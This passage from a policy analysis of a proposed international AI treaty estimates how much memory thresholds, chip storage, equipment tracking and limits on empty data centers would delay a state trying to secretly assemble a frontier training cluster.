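The treaty proposal also discusses destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, a much longer delay than any other rule would create. The proposal argues that this is probably not worth losing all permitted uses, because monitoring seems feasible. Destruction also wouldn't eliminate a hidden stock, which would become more valuable once everyone else had destroyed theirs. The draft instead lets the council cap yearly chip production, so that no state can build up a surplus before it leaves the treaty.

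### Counting memory as well as speed

A violator could keep each of its sites below the registration threshold and train across all of them. A threshold based only on speed makes this easier with older chips. About 50 A100s match the speed of 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times as much, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman found that chips with a lot of memory for their speed are the most useful to a violator, because they reduce the losses from slow links between sites.

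In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An unregistered site could then have at most 16 of these A100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

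More sites also take longer to set up. If 100 crews each equip one site a day, 4,000 sites take 40 days and 20,000 take 200. A violator could avoid the extra delay of about five months by hiring more crews, but then more people would know about the project.

A memory limit would need no new technology and would burden permitted users little, although someone with 17 A100s would have to register them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that this limit might be enough to address distributed training. If it isn't, governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but tracking would become harder and more intrusive. Neither change would delay a violator with 100,000 chips at one site, because a cluster that large is far above both limits.

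### What Plan A assumes about hidden chips

Plan A is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would use power consumption and manufacturers' customer records to find existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. The technology to monitor these sites would take one to two years to develop.

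The AI Futures Project estimates that this search could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 20.2 million frontier chips, as Epoch AI estimates, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, three times the number in the warehouse case. Even a very successful search could leave enough for a large hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project considers this possibility in some detail, including a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, and concludes that it would probably fail. A site under a dam would at least avoid the wait for a grid connection.

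Under Plan A, each side's newest computers would be on territory the other side can reach, so a state that openly abandoned the deal would probably lose them. It would then have to rely on older or hidden chips, but placing the newest computers this way would not make hidden chips take longer to assemble.

Ordinary computer owners would notice little change at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government trying to get around the rules with consumer hardware would need 5 to 10% of the world's computers, too many to collect secretly. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, Plan A suggests setting tradable limits on it or redesigning the chips to be useless for AI training.

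### Taking declared clusters apart

Rules aimed directly at assembly would remove something a working cluster needs, and the added delay is the time it takes to put it back. The table gives rough estimates of this delay for 100,000 H100s, calculated from the assembly times for each type of site.

| Measure | Step it lengthens | Added months, declared chips | Added months, undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
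| Switch off, leave everything connected | Commissioning | Up to 1 | None |
| Remove links between servers, keep the parts nearby | Network | 0.8–3 | None |
| Hold switches and transceivers abroad | Network | 6.5–18 | None |
| Move servers to sealed storage | Racking | 2.5–6 | None |
| Track network equipment | Network | Prevents quiet replacement of parts held abroad | 4–12, if the violator has no stock |
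| Limit empty prepared halls | Power and cooling | 2–5 on top of sealed storage | 2–5, or 9.5–30 if it must build a new site |

A government can still reunite chips with switches and transceivers that are stored separately. If both are in the same country, transport takes days. If the fiber is still in the hall, 250 people would need ten days to plug in the transceivers and check 300,000 links, at five minutes per link. If the fiber had also been removed, this work would take about two months. Retesting adds two to four weeks in either case.

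Storing the parts in another country is much harder to undo, because the violator would have to seize or replace them. At 2026 waiting times, replacements would take 6 to 15 months. Both sides would have to trust the host country to refuse to return the parts early. A government with its own transceiver factories could replace the parts sooner, so this rule would delay China less than most other states.

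Permitted uses would suffer less if inspectors left small groups of chips connected. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips with fast links only to one another can still run a model that answers users' questions. A model with 1.8 trillion weights in 16-bit form fits on 45 H100s, but training it takes at least 135, slightly more than the group has. Newer chips remove this barrier, since 128 GB300s have more than three times the memory that training requires. Inspectors would then have to rely on the limit on outgoing data to hinder training. At one megabyte per second, a group would need 42 days to send a single set of gradients.

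Scher and Thiergart think such limits probably need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need continuous access to the hardware. More elaborate devices would take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server enclosures and network taps, which would check the data passing between chips, still have to be designed and manufactured, or adapted from existing products. The limits would also need exemptions for permitted large-scale training and some scientific computing.

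The usefulness of these bandwidth limits is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that they are "increasingly questionable", because training can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The draft treaty limits connections between unregistered groups to 25 gigabits per second in total, about 1/256 of what 16 H100s normally have, which is only slightly stricter than that hundredth. A limit that lets out only text is thousands of times stricter and should be more effective.

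Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for a text-only limit. Declared chips could generate a model's attempts at tasks and send them out as text, and a smaller hidden cluster could use them to improve the model. The declared chips would need regular copies of the updated weights, so inspectors would have to restrict incoming data too. Inspectors could also use a method listed in the draft treaty, which is to rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the outputs match.

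Requiring operators to move the servers out of the hall would add more delay than requiring them only to disconnect the servers, because workers would have to mount and connect all 12,500 again. If the state still has a prepared site, this takes 2.5 to 6 months, including commissioning. In Gan's model, this kind of delay helps an agreement remain stable for longer. Inspectors could also require operators to drain liquid-cooled racks before storage, which would add refilling and leak tests to the reassembly.

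A seal on the storeroom adds no assembly time, since anyone can break it in minutes. But if a camera or sensor reports the break at once, the seal brings detection forward to the day someone opens the room. The other parties would then have the whole breakout time to respond. For 100,000 H100s at a prepared site and a training run the size of Grok 4's, the breakout time is at least 7.3 months, which is enough for a fast response but not for a slow one of 12 months.

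Seals are the most mature of these measures. According to the draft treaty, nuclear facilities around the world have more than 23,000 IAEA seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. The drawback is that the chips can't be used while they are in storage. At the treaty's price for H100s, 100,000 idle chips would be worth about $3.1 billion, and they would lose value as newer chips appear.

### Tracking network and cooling equipment

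None of these storage rules affect chips that a state never declared. But those chips still need a network and a building, so rules about other equipment can delay their assembly into a cluster. If a violator at a prepared site had to wait for transceivers, its assembly time would increase from 2.5–6 months to 6.5–18 months.

The draft treaty partly covers the equipment needed to turn chips into a cluster. It defines "AI hardware" to include networking, power and cooling equipment, and its register would list the connections used in each declared cluster. Its production monitoring would cover AI chips and "relevant hardware", but a later annex would have to define that term.

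Tracking this equipment is difficult because it has many ordinary uses. The transceivers for 100,000 H100s are about 0.4% of a year's world output, so only nearly complete records would reveal that they were missing. Sales of transformers and air-cooled chillers would be even less informative, since factories and hospitals buy them too. Reporting every sale would burden cloud companies and network operators that have nothing to do with AI training.

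Inspectors could reduce that burden by tracking only the parts with few other buyers, such as the largest switches and the coolant distribution units for high-power racks. A stock of 1,389 GB300 racks needs about 140 coolant distribution units, and an unexplained order for that many would stand out more than an order for chillers. But many industrial firms could build these units, which are mainly pumps and a heat exchanger. Tracking cooling equipment is therefore more likely to alert inspectors to a hidden cluster than to delay its assembly.

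Tracking also has to begin early. A state that stored switches and transceivers before the agreement took effect would lose no time at all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports Mueller's broader objection that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that total control of its infrastructure is unrealistic at best. Mueller is probably right about small clusters and ordinary network equipment. The objection is weaker for 100,000 chips at one site, which need 175 megawatts and cannot run in just any building.

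### Limiting empty data centers

Under a limit on prepared capacity, inspectors would compare each large site's power and cooling with the computers inside it. The owner of an empty hall would have to fill it with permitted equipment, remove its cooling and electrical systems, or accept regular visits. A violator would then have no prepared site for its chips. A state that had removed its cooling would need just under four months to reinstall the 83 chillers for 100,000 H100s at the pace xAI managed at Colossus 2.

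The agreement makes such a limit more important, because if a state moves its chips into monitored facilities or sealed storage, the halls they came from may still have power, cooling and a network. Plan A could leave many of these halls, unless the whitesites are mostly the buildings that already house the chips.

The limit on empty capacity would have constrained companies little in 2026, because Microsoft and Amazon had more chips than places to put them. It would constrain them more in a normal market, where operators keep spare halls for growth and for replacing old hardware. Letting each company keep perhaps a tenth of its capacity empty would cover much of that need, but a company with 10 gigawatts of data centers could keep a gigawatt empty, enough for more than five clusters of 100,000 H100s. A fixed ceiling for each site, well below the 175 megawatts that one such cluster needs,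 would be safer.

A state with a large cloud industry could still clear the ordinary servers out of working data centers, as Meta did to make room for 129,000 H100s. The limit might then add only the time needed to remove those servers. But clearing that much space would interrupt services and involve many employees, so other parties would have more to notice than if the chips arrived at an empty hall.

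The limit needs more inspection access than the draft treaty provides, but no new technology. The treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and provides for no routine visits to data centers without AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count between 335 and 1,325 data centers of 10 megawatts or more worldwide, so regular checks in the countries with the most sites would require a separate right of access.
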